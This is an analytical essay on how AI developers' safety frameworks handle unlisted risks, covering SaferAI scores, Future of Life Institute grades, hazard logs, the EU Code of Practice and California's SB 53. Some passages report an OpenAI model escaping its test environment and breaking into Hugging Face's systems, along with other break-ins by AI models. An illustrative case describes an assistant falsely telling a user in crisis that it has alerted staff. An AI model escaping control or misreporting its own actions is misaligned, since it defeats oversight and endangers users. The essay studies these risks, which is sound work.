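To find missing paths to harm, a developer can keep its list and search more widely within each category. For the cyberattack category, staff could ask how a model might cause harm during training, testing, internal use and public release, and who controls the model's connections at each stage. The search has to include the test arrangements of the developer and its contractors. All four of Anthropic's incidents occurred in such arrangements, which a search limited to the released product would have left out.

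## What ratings of developers' frameworks found

In their published frameworks, developers promise almost no search for unlisted risks, whether new kinds of harm or new routes to a familiar one. SaferAI, a French nonprofit, has scored the frameworks against a benchmark drawn from older industries. In its most detailed study, Stelling and colleagues gave nine of twelve frameworks 0% for identifying unknown risks and gave none more than 10%.

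A score of 0% means the subject doesn't appear in the framework, but people at the company may still be looking for unknown risks.

### How SaferAI scores a framework

Stelling and colleagues use 65 criteria in four groups: risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and risk governance. Each group counts for a quarter of the total, and the criteria within it have different weights. Every criterion gets a score of 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. A bare mention receives 10%, a structured approach with important gaps receives 50%, and an exemplary approach receives 100%. The steps are smaller near the bottom because the scorers wanted to separate a bare mention from no mention.

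The scorers read only the frameworks. SaferAI's first ratings, from October 2024, also counted system cards and research papers, so those results aren't comparable with the later ones. Stelling and colleagues narrowed the scope because a framework commits a company to keep doing something, while a paper may describe something it did once, and because counting papers would have favored companies that publish a lot. News readers could easily miss this restriction. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) said a score of 100% meant that a company had implemented measures in an exemplary way, but SaferAI had not inspected what the companies did.

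Risk identification has three parts:

- Known risks (40%): the developer covers the main risks in the research literature and justifies anything it leaves out.
- Unknown risks (20%): the developer commits to a search for risks it hasn't listed, carried out by its own staff and by outsiders.
- Risk modelling (40%): the developer works out step by step how each harm could happen, and publishes the result.

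The part on known risks uses its own fixed list. For chatbots, Stelling and colleagues expect a developer to cover cybersecurity, CBRN, manipulation, and loss of control, including automated AI research. The list omits emotional reliance, so a developer that ignored that risk would probably lose no marks in this part.

A developer gets full marks for unknown risks only if it commits to a dedicated search before release, describes the time, resources, access and expertise the searchers will have, and explains why these are enough. Work by the developer's own staff counts for 70% of this part of the score and work by outsiders for 30%.

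Amazon scored highest, at 10%. Its framework describes a network of internal and external red teamers who are "critical in surfacing early insights into emerging critical capabilities". Stelling and colleagues took this as a sign that Amazon knows testing can produce unexpected results, but Amazon doesn't commit to looking for new kinds of risk. NVIDIA and G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, each got 10% for the internal search and 0% for the external one, for an overall score of 7%.

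### The results for twelve developers

The last column below comes from the risk treatment group. It covers whether a developer has a way to update its risk models to include new risks found after release.

| Developer | Known risks | Unknown risks | Risk modelling | Risk identification overall | Acting on a new risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 63% | 0% | 18% | 32% | 10% |
| Anthropic | 38% | 0% | 29% | 26% | 10% |
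| Meta | 18% | 0% | 41% | 23% | 75% |
| Google DeepMind | 43% | 0% | 13% | 22% | 10% |
| xAI | 25% | 0% | 31% | 22% | 0% |
| G42 | 25% | 7% | 15% | 17% | 25% |
| NVIDIA | 18% | 7% | 14% | 14% | 0% |
| Magic | 25% | 0% | 4% | 12% | 0% |
| Amazon | 13% | 10% | 11% | 11% | 0% |
| Microsoft | 13% | 0% | 5% | 7% | 10% |
| Naver | 13% | 0% | 4% | 7% | 0% |
| Cohere | 10% | 0% | 9% | 7% | 0% |

The median for risk identification is 16%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score of an imaginary developer that copied the best answer to every criterion from any of the twelve. For risk identification, it works out as:

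0.40 × 63 + 0.20 × 10 + 0.40 × 49 = 47%

The 49% for risk modelling is higher than Meta's 41% because other companies did better than Meta on some of the criteria. Only two of the 47 points come from unknown risks. A developer could therefore double OpenAI's score for risk modelling by adopting its competitors' practices, but those competitors have almost no practices for finding unlisted hazards.

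Ten of the twelve developers score 10% or less for acting on a new risk. All twelve score 10% or less for incorporating red-team findings into their risk models, and 0% for promising not to interfere with outside testers' findings. So even if someone makes a surprising discovery, there is no set process for handling it.

The developers also score poorly on explaining why they leave risks out. OpenAI scores highest, at 50%, mainly because it publishes criteria for which risks it tracks. Cohere says it excludes some risks, including nuclear weapons and models that copy themselves, because research on them is immature. It scores only 10%, and Stelling and colleagues object that it doesn't say what would lead it to reconsider.

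### How Meta led without a search

In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute published an earlier set of scores, based on SaferAI's criteria, for five developers. Meta came first in risk identification with 33%, ahead of Anthropic (28%), OpenAI (27%), Google DeepMind (17%) and xAI (5%). Meta scored 13% for known risks, 0% for unknown risks and 69% for risk modelling:

0.40 × 13 + 0.20 × 0 + 0.40 × 69 = 33%

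Meta had the best score for identifying risks, although its list was one of the shortest and it hadn't promised to look for risks beyond that list. It did well because it had published scenarios for each catastrophe on the list and described how its staff develop them. Stelling and colleagues use the same three weights, and the current leader, OpenAI, also scores 0% for unknown risks.

Identifying unknown risks counts for a fifth of the risk identification score, which is a quarter of the total, so it makes up 5% of a developer's overall score. Monitoring for new risks after release counts for another 1.25%. A developer that did neither could in principle still score almost 94%.

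The 5% weight is above the scheme's average of about 1.5% per criterion. The bigger problem is that a weighted average lets a strong score make up for a missing one, even though the protections aren't interchangeable in practice. However carefully Meta's staff analyze cyberattacks, their work won't help a user who has stopped calling friends. An assessor could address this by reporting the score for unknown risks separately, or by capping the risk identification score if a developer doesn't search for unknown risks.

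### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The Future of Life Institute graded nine companies for its Summer 2026 index, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. A panel of seven outside experts gave letter grades in six areas, including safety frameworks. The indicators in that area are SaferAI's four groups of criteria. SaferAI also supplied evidence, but the panel decided the grades.

| Developer | SaferAI's overall score (Stelling and colleagues) | Safety-framework grade (Future of Life Institute) |
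|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B- |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ |
| Meta | 21% | C- |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C |
| xAI | 16% | D |

The two assessments rank the companies in almost the same order. Meta and Google DeepMind swap places, but SaferAI's scores for them are only one point apart. This agreement is some evidence that the ranking is right, but it would be stronger evidence if the assessments had used different criteria. AI Lab Watch, a website that also considers what companies do outside their frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, according to Stelling and colleagues.

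The other four companies in the index haven't published a framework. DeepSeek and Mistral got an F. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D-, partly because the reviewers gave them credit for having safety teams. That is one step below the grade for xAI, which has a framework.

Each reviewer gave one grade for all four indicators together and decided how much each indicator should count, so readers can't tell from Anthropic's B- what the panel thought of the company's search for unlisted risks. The reviewers' comments are more useful here. One reviewer criticised an "overly narrow definition of dangerous capabilities" and the lack of any discussion of how companies choose their risks. The same reviewer thought the usual focus was out of touch with real risks, including deaths. Another comment was that Meta's framework narrows what counts as a risk within its scope.

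The index has a similar limitation, because the institute chose its 37 indicators in advance. The institute added indicators for serious incidents and military use in the 2026 edition. It acknowledges that harms such as AI-associated psychosis and self-harm extend well beyond what its benchmarks capture, and it plans to cover more of them.

Both sets of ratings are ageing, and some of the figures above may have changed. Stelling and colleagues scored Anthropic's policy of May 2025, which Anthropic has since rewritten, and the Future of Life Institute mentions that SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) describes a newer tracker, on which open-weight models did worst. That tracker measures how models behave as autonomous agents, so a company could do well on it without promising anything in its framework.

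### Text and practice

Anthropic published research on open-ended red teaming in 2022 and now audits its models with Petri. It still scores 0% for unknown risks because the policy that Stelling and colleagues read doesn't commit it to an open-ended search for them. OpenAI also scores 0%, which is more surprising because Campos and colleagues recommend its GPT-4o system card as a starting point for open-ended red teaming.

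Stelling and colleagues accept that a company may do more than it promises. They argue that research published once may describe an experiment the company has since stopped, and that outsiders need a commitment they can check. The sycophantic update to ChatGPT supports their argument, since OpenAI's research on emotional reliance wasn't tied to releases and didn't delay the update.

Companies also have a legal reason to promise less. California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish a framework, and a company can be liable for up to $1 million each time it violates its framework. A cautious lawyer might well remove a promise to search for unknown risks, because the company would struggle to prove that it had searched thoroughly enough. Stelling and colleagues concede that detailed commitments can create liability, but they consider this part of the accountability frameworks are meant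 to provide.

Developers can also fail to do what their frameworks say. xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although its framework committed it to sharing evaluation results. Stelling and colleagues score whether a commitment is present, but they can't judge the quality of the process behind it. If the invented chat company ran a two-hour SWIFT session before every major release but left this out of its framework, it would score 0% for unknown risks. A competitor that described a well-funded red team in detail but never assembled one might score 75%.

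The ratings are therefore good evidence of what developers have promised, but weak evidence of how much they search for hazards. To learn that, someone would have to visit the companies or at least read their hazard logs.

### An aspirational benchmark

Stelling and colleagues describe their benchmark as aspirational. They acknowledge that low scores may be natural in a young field, since aviation and nuclear power took decades to develop the practices the criteria are based on. But they also note that a developer that copied the best current practice on every criterion would score 54% overall, three times the median of 18%. Most companies could therefore do much better without developing new practices.

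This argument doesn't work for unknown risks, where the highest score is 10%. No current framework shows that a developer can promise a proper search for them. But OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework included a "dedicated workstream" for finding new categories of risk, so at least one developer once thought such a promise was feasible. A later version dropped the workstream.

Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies may score badly for two reasons. In governance, where the ceiling is 75%, good practices exist but most companies haven't adopted them. In risk analysis, where the ceiling is 39%, the methods may not exist yet. Both reasons probably apply to the search for unknown risks. The chat company could run a HAZOP on its flag queue next week, but nobody has a proven way to search everything a general-purpose model might do. A developer can still commit to a search it knows will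 be incomplete, as companies in other industries do.

They also distinguish two purposes a framework can serve. Vague and changeable wording may be appropriate if the framework mainly helps staff learn, but the wording has to be specific if regulators and the public are supposed to hold the company to it. A commitment to search for hazards could serve both purposes, because a company can promise how it will search without predicting what it will find.

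### Judgement in the scoring

Scorers have to decide, for example, whether a passage addresses a criterion "partially" (25%) or "moderately" (50%). At SaferAI, one researcher wrote the first set of scores for risk identification, and two others then checked them for consistency between companies. The reviewers could see the first scores, so their agreement is less convincing than if they had scored the frameworks separately. Stelling and colleagues published the quotations and reasoning behind all 780 scores, so readers can identify exactly which judgments they disagree with.

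Comparing the July 2025 scores with the current ones gives some idea of how much judgement matters. For these three companies, Stelling and colleagues used frameworks that date from before July 2025:

| Developer | Known risks | Unknown risks | Risk modelling | Risk identification overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 30% → 38% | 0% → 0% | 41% → 29% | 28% → 26% |
| OpenAI | 30% → 63% | 3% → 0% | 36% → 18% | 27% → 32% |
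| Meta | 13% → 18% | 0% → 0% | 69% → 41% | 33% → 23% |

The companies had probably not changed their texts between the two rounds, yet OpenAI's score for known risks doubled and its score for risk modelling halved. SaferAI had partly reworded the criteria, which may explain some of this. Either way, neither a ten-point difference between two companies nor OpenAI's replacement of Meta in first place means much.

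The scores for unknown risks hardly changed. Judging whether a document mentions a subject is much easier than judging how well the company has dealt with it, so the finding that most developers don't commit to searching for unknown risks is more reliable than any of the rankings.

When a company changes its framework, the scores can help show what the new version lost. Google DeepMind's second framework listed what staff would use to monitor a model after release, including misuse incidents and updated threat models. In the third, from September 2025, the company replaced this list with the general phrase "post-market monitoring", and its score for monitoring safeguards fell. That version also added harmful manipulation to the company's list of risks, even as it became vaguer about how the company would learn from use.

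### SaferAI's part in the ratings

Three of the six people who wrote the study by Stelling and colleagues also helped write the framework by Campos and colleagues, which the study used as its benchmark. They may well give more credit to companies that organise risk management the way they would. A company with a sound but different approach could lose marks for its structure. This is a reason to look at the individual criteria, many of which are hard to object to, before relying on the total score.

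SaferAI also helped write G42's framework, which came third overall with 24%. Stelling and colleagues disclose this several times. People who help write a document and later mark it will probably recognise their own ideas in it, and G42 has some of the highest scores in the study, including 90% for both its risk committee and its use of external auditors. Its overall ranking is therefore weak evidence that it manages risk better than Meta or Google DeepMind.

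The conflict of interest doesn't seem to have affected the scores for finding hazards. G42 got 17% for risk identification, about the median, and 7% for unknown risks. If SaferAI's staff had wanted to make their client look good, a paragraph promising an open-ended search would have been an easy way.

 

The Future of Life Institute's panel is a partial check on SaferAI's judgement, but it doesn't cover G42. A better check would be to have a group with no connection to SaferAI score a few of the same frameworks without seeing the existing marks.

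### Searches other than red teaming

The criteria for unknown risks begin with a broad requirement that a developer commit to a process for identifying risks that "could arise from the model", including new routes to listed harms. But the remaining requirements concern the time, access and expertise of an "open-ended red team". If the chat company's framework described a HAZOP of the whole service, carried out by reviewers, engineers and a member of the release team, a generous scorer would accept it as an equivalent search, but a strict one might object that there is no red team and that a late flag arises from the review queue, not the model.

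Stelling and colleagues seem to have looked for alternatives, because they report that developers describe no other process for identifying novel risks. They also suggest that a search could be as simple as a literature review. But they may have given too little credit to Meta, whose framework describes regular threat-modelling exercises and workshops with experts, and allows for "entirely new risk domains". They scored this at 50% under monitoring after release, but gave Meta 0% under unknown risks, where they wanted a search before release.

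Threat-modelling workshops don't need a released model, so Meta could reasonably claim some credit for both. If the scorers had given it 50% for the internal part of the search, the effect on risk identification would have been:

0.50 × 0.70 × 0.20 = 7 percentage points

Meta would then have scored 30% instead of 23%, just behind OpenAI. The effect on its total would have been less than two points.

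NVIDIA's framework also uses methods familiar to safety engineers. The company keeps a "comprehensive repository of potential hazards" and rates each risk by multiplying its likelihood, severity and observability, much as an FMEA team does. The framework scores 75% for tracking risks but only 7% for finding unknown ones. These scores seem fair, because a repository gives staff somewhere to record hazards but doesn't help them find any.

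NVIDIA and Cohere emphasise risks in particular domains of use and don't focus only on catastrophes, according to METR. This may have lowered their scores on a benchmark designed for catastrophic risk. Cohere had the lowest overall score, 8%, but the highest for setting priorities, because it starts from what its models can do and then assesses the likelihood and severity of the harms. It also scored 50% for its monitoring after release, which is mostly for security flaws. If the scorers had counted this monitoring and Meta's workshops as searches for unknown risks, the other ten frameworks would still have scored 10% or less for such searches.

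## How a newly found hazard enters a framework

Most developers' frameworks have no instructions for staff who make a surprising discovery. In older safety-critical industries, an engineer who finds a new hazard enters it in a hazard log (called a risk register in general risk management), which records every known hazard with its owner, status and controls. A log entry commits a company to dealing with one hazard in one product, but a category in a safety framework can delay every future model, so the company also needs a rule for moving hazards from the log to the framework. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI contains part of such a rule, while California's statute specifies which kinds of catastrophe count.

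### One hazard through the log

Suppose a reviewer at the chat company reads a random sample of unflagged conversations. In one, the assistant tells a user in crisis that it has alerted a member of staff, and she replies that she will wait for the call. The assistant has not alerted anyone and has no way to do so.

1. The reviewer opens an entry the same day: "The assistant falsely claims to have called for help, and the user stops looking for it elsewhere." The reviewer doesn't have to show that this happens often.
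2. The person who keeps the log assigns an owner. Here it is the head of the release team, who has the authority to change the assistant.
3. The owner's team triages the hazard by severity and likelihood. It searches 20,000 past conversations with distressed users and finds ten false claims, or one in 2,000. If the service has a million such conversations a year, about 500 of them will contain a false promise. The team expects several deaths over the life of the service, which makes the risk 1C, or High, on the American military scale.
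4. The team adds controls. Within a day, a filter replaces the false promise with crisis-line details. Over the next month, engineers give the assistant a real way to raise a flag and let it confirm the flag only when the queue software returns a receipt.
5. Testers check the controls. They run 60,000 simulated crisis conversations and find no false claims, so they can be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 20,000, a tenth of what it was.
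6. A named official accepts the remaining risk, now 1D, and the owner closes the entry. The log keeps the reason, the test results and the conditions for reopening it, such as a new model or a change to the queue software.

A team might also close an entry because it duplicates another, the feature no longer exists, or the risk seems too small to act on. The recorded reason matters most in the last case. If a complaint arrives a year later, staff can see who made the judgement and on what evidence, so they don't have to start again.

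After closing the entry for this assistant, the company still has to decide whether to test every future model for false claims about its own actions, and whether to delay a release over them. It could use a simple escalation rule for such decisions. The log's keeper would send an entry to the people who run the framework if it was still rated High after controls, or if the same hazard appeared in two products or two successive models. They would have to reply by a set date and either add the hazard to the framework's list, put it under study, or decline and explain why. For example, the keeper would send them the entry on false promises of help if the next model made such promises too. That hazard matters to the framework because a model that misreports its actions to users may also misreport them to its developers.

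### What the EU's code requires

The safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) gives developers a way to show that they comply with the AI Act's duties for the most capable models. The chapter is voluntary, and following it isn't conclusive proof of compliance. The independent experts who led the drafting assumed that only about five to 15 companies would have these duties.

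In Commitment 2, signatories promise to identify a model's "systemic risks". The AI Act reserves this term for risks specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must also be able to spread at scale to the products that other companies build on the model, and it must have a significant impact on the EU market, through the model's reach or its effects on health, safety, security, rights or society.

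Under Measure 2.1, every signatory must assess four specified risks: CBRN, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. It must also look for others through a structured process:

1. Staff compile a list of candidates under five broad types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights, and society as a whole. They must draw on a list of examples that includes major accidents, public mental health, privacy, economic security and the welfare of animals. They also have to consider outside research, incidents and near misses, experience with similar models, and anything relevant that the AI Office, the European Commission's supervisor for these models, has told them.
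2. They analyse each candidate's nature and its possible sources. The sources in the Code include what a model can do and how it tends to behave, as well as circumstances such as the number of users and the level of human oversight.
3. They decide which candidates are systemic risks.

Measure 2.2 then requires scenarios for each identified risk, describing how it might materialise.

Emotional reliance shows how much this process demands. Suppose the chat company builds its own model, and the model is among the most advanced. Staff could hardly leave reliance off the list of candidates, since public mental health is one of the examples they must use. At the third step, the result is less certain:

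| Characteristic in the Code | Does emotional reliance have it? |
|---|---|
| Specific to the most advanced capabilities (essential) | Doubtful: better conversation and memory may increase it, but people became attached to much weaker chatbots |
| Significant impact on the EU market (essential) | Plausible with 100 million users |
| Can spread at scale to other companies' products (essential) | Yes, if the company sells its model to makers of other assistants |
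| Grows with the model's reach (contributing) | Yes |
| Hard to reverse (contributing) | Partly: friendships can recover, but a death is permanent |
| Materialises rapidly (contributing) | No |

A company could in good faith include or exclude reliance, depending mainly on how it answers the first row. Slowness alone wouldn't rule the risk out, because speed is only a contributing characteristic. In OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, by contrast, a harm that develops slowly doesn't qualify unless nobody can remedy it.

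The late flags would probably not count as a separate risk, because the chapter covers models and not the systems companies build around them. Signatories do recognise that they should consider those systems as far as they can reasonably foresee them, so a shortage of night-shift reviewers would matter mainly by making another risk worse.

Once a company identifies an extra systemic risk, it must treat it much like the four specified risks. It must evaluate the model, estimate the probability and severity of harm, set criteria for acceptable risk, and hold back the model until the risk meets them. The evaluations must include open-ended testing to find unexpected behaviour. However, the Code requires this testing as part of analysing each identified risk, so most of it will take place within categories staff have already chosen.

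#### What a signatory has to record

Before release, a signatory sends the AI Office a report on the model. The report describes the process used to look for risks beyond the four, the assumptions about how people will use the model, and the justification for the risks staff identified. The signatory must also keep track of its key decisions in case the AI Office asks about them. These measures don't explicitly require a reason for each candidate staff considered and dropped. An official could still ask why reliance is missing, but the public may have no way to find out, because signatories publish summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks and can remove sensitive commercial information.

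The Code also covers hazards that appear after release. A company must reassess its framework at least every 12 months, or sooner if a serious incident or near miss suggests that a risk has become unacceptable. If it has reason to suspect that its model was involved in a user's death, it must report this to the AI Office within ten days. For serious harm to someone's physical or mental health, the limit is 15 days. The report must include a root cause analysis, and the company must use what it learns when assessing risk. If someone had died waiting for the phone call in the chat company example, this reporting duty would have brought the false promise to the regulator's attention even if nobody had logged it.

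### How signatories and the Commission have used it

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which is also the public summary of the framework OpenAI maintains for the EU, lists the four specified risks and no others. OpenAI mentions a "variety of structured processes" for identifying risks but doesn't describe the candidates it considered, so a reader can't tell whether it searched widely and concluded that nothing else qualified or stopped at the compulsory four.

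The risks listed in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also fit within the EU's four risk categories, since the EU counts automated AI research under loss of control. Neither company wrote its policy as a summary for the EU, so these policies are weaker evidence of how the companies carry out Measure 2.1.

OpenAI's treatment of manipulation seems to fall short of the Code, which requires measurable tiers for each of the four specified risks, including at least one tier that the model hasn't reached. The Code allows other criteria only for other risks. Manipulation is one of the four, but OpenAI publishes no tiers for it. The AI Office receives an unredacted version, which may contain more. If it doesn't, OpenAI has set no threshold for manipulation, even though the risk is on the compulsory list.

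The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict their sale, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025).

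The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Companies whose models carry systemic risk got additional questions about their duties to assess and reduce that risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* lists cybersecurity, safety and copyright as the subjects of the requests. In September, after the summer's break-ins by AI models, a spokesman said the Commission could withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

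By October the AI Office had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic about those incidents, because it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Legal experts disagree about whether the AI Act covers the incidents. The subjects Virkkunen named don't include the search for unlisted risks, though the requests may cover it. The Commission has so far given little public indication of how wide a search it expects.

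The list of four risks can also become outdated. When the experts who led the drafting finished in July 2025, they recommended a review about every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases. They also wanted the AI Office to set up a foresight unit, because they had found that it was "nobody's job" there to watch the frontier of AI development. Without such a unit, the AI Office is less likely to send signatories the warnings they are supposed to consider under Measure 2.1.

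### California's definition in the statute

California's SB 53 also requires large developers to publish a framework, but the legislature decided which catastrophes the framework must cover. The statute defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or to a crime such as murder, extortion or theft.

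This definition is easier to enforce than a duty to search. A court can count the injured and decide whether a model evaded control, whereas the EU's text often leaves companies to judge what is "appropriate". But a developer that discovers a new kind of catastrophe has no duty under this definition to add it, however many people it might kill. The legislature would have to amend the law. Emotional reliance meets neither part of the definition because it doesn't happen in a single incident and involves none of the listed conduct.

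OpenAI uses one document to comply with both the Californian and EU laws, whose definition of systemic risk gives 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident as an example. That figure comes from the Californian law, and the EU's text contains no such figure. If staff used it as the test for systemic risk, they could screen out slow harms that the EU wants them at least to consider.

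### Developers' own routes for new categories

OpenAI once had a more explicit route for adding new risks than either law requires. Its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) described its list of tracked risks as "almost certainly not exhaustive" and made "seeking out unknown-unknowns" one of its five elements. The Preparedness team, which ran the tests, also had to watch for new kinds of catastrophic risk and make the case for adding them. The team put each case in its monthly report, with the evidence for and against. The case then went through the Safety Advisory Group to the company's leadership and board, as release decisions did. Urgent risks had a faster procedure.

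This process resembles the escalation rule for a hazard log, with a named team, a regular report and a required decision. One weakness was that the sample scorecard included a row for unknown unknowns, rated "low" both before and after safeguards. The ratings were only illustrative, but no team could fill in that row meaningfully, because it can't rate a risk it hasn't identified.

OpenAI ran a public competition for ideas about catastrophic misuse. OpenAI's *Frontier risk and preparedness* reports that the competition drew hundreds of entries in half a dozen languages, and that ten winners each received $25,000 in credits for using OpenAI's models. The judges assessed entries on technical rigour, uniqueness, clarity and the scale of the potential damage. Winning ideas included interfering with patients' medication doses, disrupting flight paths by radio, and setting off a financial crisis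 in a strategically important country. The competition gave OpenAI several specific scenarios that no category on its risk list names.

About 70% of the entrants emphasised persuasion. This is weaker evidence of danger than it looks, because the competition's announcement had listed "individualized persuasion" first among the risks the new team would track. The competition also covered only misuse, which excluded concerns about harm to lonely people from an assistant that works as designed.

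In a February 2025 progress report for the Paris AI summit, OpenAI (2025) still described a workstream on unknown unknowns as part of its framework. Version 2 of the framework, published two months later, has no such workstream. Instead, it has five research categories, the waiting list to which OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological capabilities. The list also includes autonomous replication and deliberate underperformance in tests. OpenAI promises to develop threat models and tests for these categories, and its Safety Advisory Group periodically reviews the results.

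A waiting list like this is useful because staff can work on a risk before they know how to measure it, but somebody has to think of the risk first. OpenAI still says it will update its categories when it learns something significant, but this version of the framework no longer includes a standing search for new risks.

OpenAI didn't make persuasion a research category either. According to Fortune (2025), safety experts were split over the revision as a whole, with some praising its clearer categories and its attention to newer threats such as autonomous replication. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* objects that persuasion should at least have become a research category. That seems right, because research categories don't have capability thresholds, and OpenAI's argument that society as a whole has to solve many of these problems is only a reason to doubt that a threshold would help.

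Meta can add new risk domains through its regular threat-modelling exercises and expert workshops. Google DeepMind promises to keep assessing whether severe risks could arise in other domains and to update its framework if they do, and it added harmful manipulation in 2025. Meta's commitment is easier to check because an outsider could ask when the last workshop took place and who attended, while Google DeepMind could keep its promise with anything from a single meeting to a major study.

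### Objections to an open duty

#### Attention

A longer list could take experts away from the worst risks. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is an appropriate time for evaluating most systemic risks. At that rate, the four specified risks take 80 business days of evaluation, and 100 risks would take 2,000, which no company could complete before every release.

The EU's process doesn't require a full evaluation of every candidate, though the objection would be sound if it did. If five people each spend half an hour on each of 100 candidates, they need 250 person-hours, or a little over six weeks of one person's time, to decide which few deserve more work.

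A short list can also misdirect attention. Hugging Face argued in *EU AI Act* (2024), its comments on the first draft of the EU's text, that the proposed list favoured remote risks over more likely ones. The company was more worried about unintended harm from immature products used on a huge scale, such as a global outage caused by faulty AI-written code. It also thought the categories suited large developers, which had already chosen them for their own frameworks.

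Hugging Face has an interest here because it hosts open models and many of its users are small developers who would find compliance expensive. It called loss of control speculative, but in 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. The sycophantic ChatGPT update, however, was the sort of unintended harm Hugging Face had described. A company that relied entirely on either side's list would have missed one of these hazards.

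The draft had six categories of risk, and the final text specifies four risks. Discrimination moved from the list to the examples that companies must consider in their wider search, and automated AI research became part of loss of control.

#### Measurement

A threshold is of little use if nobody can tell when a model has reached it, so OpenAI tracks only risks that it can measure with capability evaluations. The Code instead lets a company set other criteria when measurable tiers don't suit a risk outside the specified four, provided the company justifies those criteria and leaves a safety margin.

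For emotional reliance, the chat company might decide not to expand a new memory feature if, after three months, heavy users report seeing their friends noticeably less often than similar people without the feature. The comparison would be slow and imprecise, but it would give staff a reason to stop. But a company could write criteria so loose that nothing would ever fail them, so someone outside the company needs to read them. For now, that is mainly the AI Office.

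#### Legal exposure

A log entry can become evidence in a lawsuit. If the chat company recorded the false promises in March and a user died in April, the family's lawyers would ask what the company did in between. Staff who expect this may describe hazards vaguely or discuss them only in person.

European law reduces the problem somewhat. The AI Office must treat what it receives as confidential, and signatories recognise that reporting a serious incident isn't an admission of wrongdoing. An American court might still order a company to hand over its log. But keeping no log is also risky, because opposing lawyers could ask why the company never looked for hazards. A dated entry that names an owner and records a filter added within a day and a test result would probably help the defence more than no record.

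A company's legal exposure is greatest for recorded hazards that nobody acts on. A company that searches broadly for hazards therefore needs enough staff to triage what it finds, and its legal department could reasonably object to a search without them.

Under SB 53, a company can be liable for breaking its own framework, so a promise to "identify all serious risks" would be reckless. The company could instead promise to hold a two-day search for hazards before each major release, with at least three outside participants, since it can do this and prove that it did.

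#### Discretion

A company that wants a short risk list can find a reason to exclude almost any hazard. For example, it could decide that emotional reliance isn't specific to advanced capabilities, write this down in one sentence, and still formally comply with Measure 2.1.

Regulators have limited means to challenge such decisions. The EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The experts who led the drafting had wanted 100 in the AI Office's safety unit. If ten companies each release three major models a year, the unit will receive 30 reports a year, and it also has to test models and investigate incidents. An employee could also use the AI Office's complaint and whistleblower tools to report that a search never took place.

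This is a good argument for the fixed part of the list, because a signatory cannot choose to skip cyberattacks. It is a weaker argument against having an open part, since a company with no duty to search for other hazards has even more discretion over what it ignores.

### A broad search, a short list and published reasons

These objections mostly concern what happens after the search. In a two-stage design, the company searches broadly but gives only a few risks full treatment, and it publishes its reasons for leaving out the others. The EU's process already combines a broad search with full treatment of a few risks. Publishing the reasons for exclusion would resemble the proposal by Campos and colleagues that developers document why they exclude any known risk.

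Suppose the chat company's search produces 150 candidates. Staff choose five for full assessment and put another five under study. The remaining 140 go into the hazard log, where each has an owner or a reason for closure. Part of the published record might look like this:

| Candidate | Decision | Published reason | What would reopen the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Full assessment | The model can already find unknown flaws in software | Nothing; staff assess it for every model |
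| Emotional reliance | Under study | Harm is plausible for many users, but there is no reliable measure yet | Results of a six-month survey, or a death in which reliance may have played a part |
| False promises of help | Log only | New controls; no false promises in 60,000 test conversations | A false promise from any later model |
| Help with nuclear weapons | Not assessed further | The model adds little for anyone without fissile material | New advice from government specialists |

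The last column lets critics check the reasons. They may not be able to judge whether reliance belongs under study, but they can see that six months have passed without survey results. With this column, the company also doesn't have to reopen every decision whenever someone complains.

OpenAI came close to publishing such a record in 2025, when it explained why it had moved nuclear risks to its research categories and dropped persuasion. But the explanation covered only risks that were already on its list, and OpenAI didn't say what would lead it to add persuasion again.

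Publishing some entries would give attackers ideas, so a company might publish only a general description of them and give the details to a regulator. OpenAI did something similar when it published little more than the titles of the winning ideas from its competition. Companies could also fill the table with stock reasons, such as "Outside the scope of this framework", from which a reader learns nothing.

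The biggest weakness is the quick triage. Half an hour is enough to recognise a familiar danger, but a group could easily dismiss a slow or unfamiliar one. An outside reviewer could check for this by re-examining a random sample of the 140 rejected candidates. If the reviewer disagreed with three decisions in a sample of 20, the best estimate would be that 21 of the 140 deserve another look. With such a small sample, the true number could plausibly be from about five to 50, but even five would be worth finding before the release.
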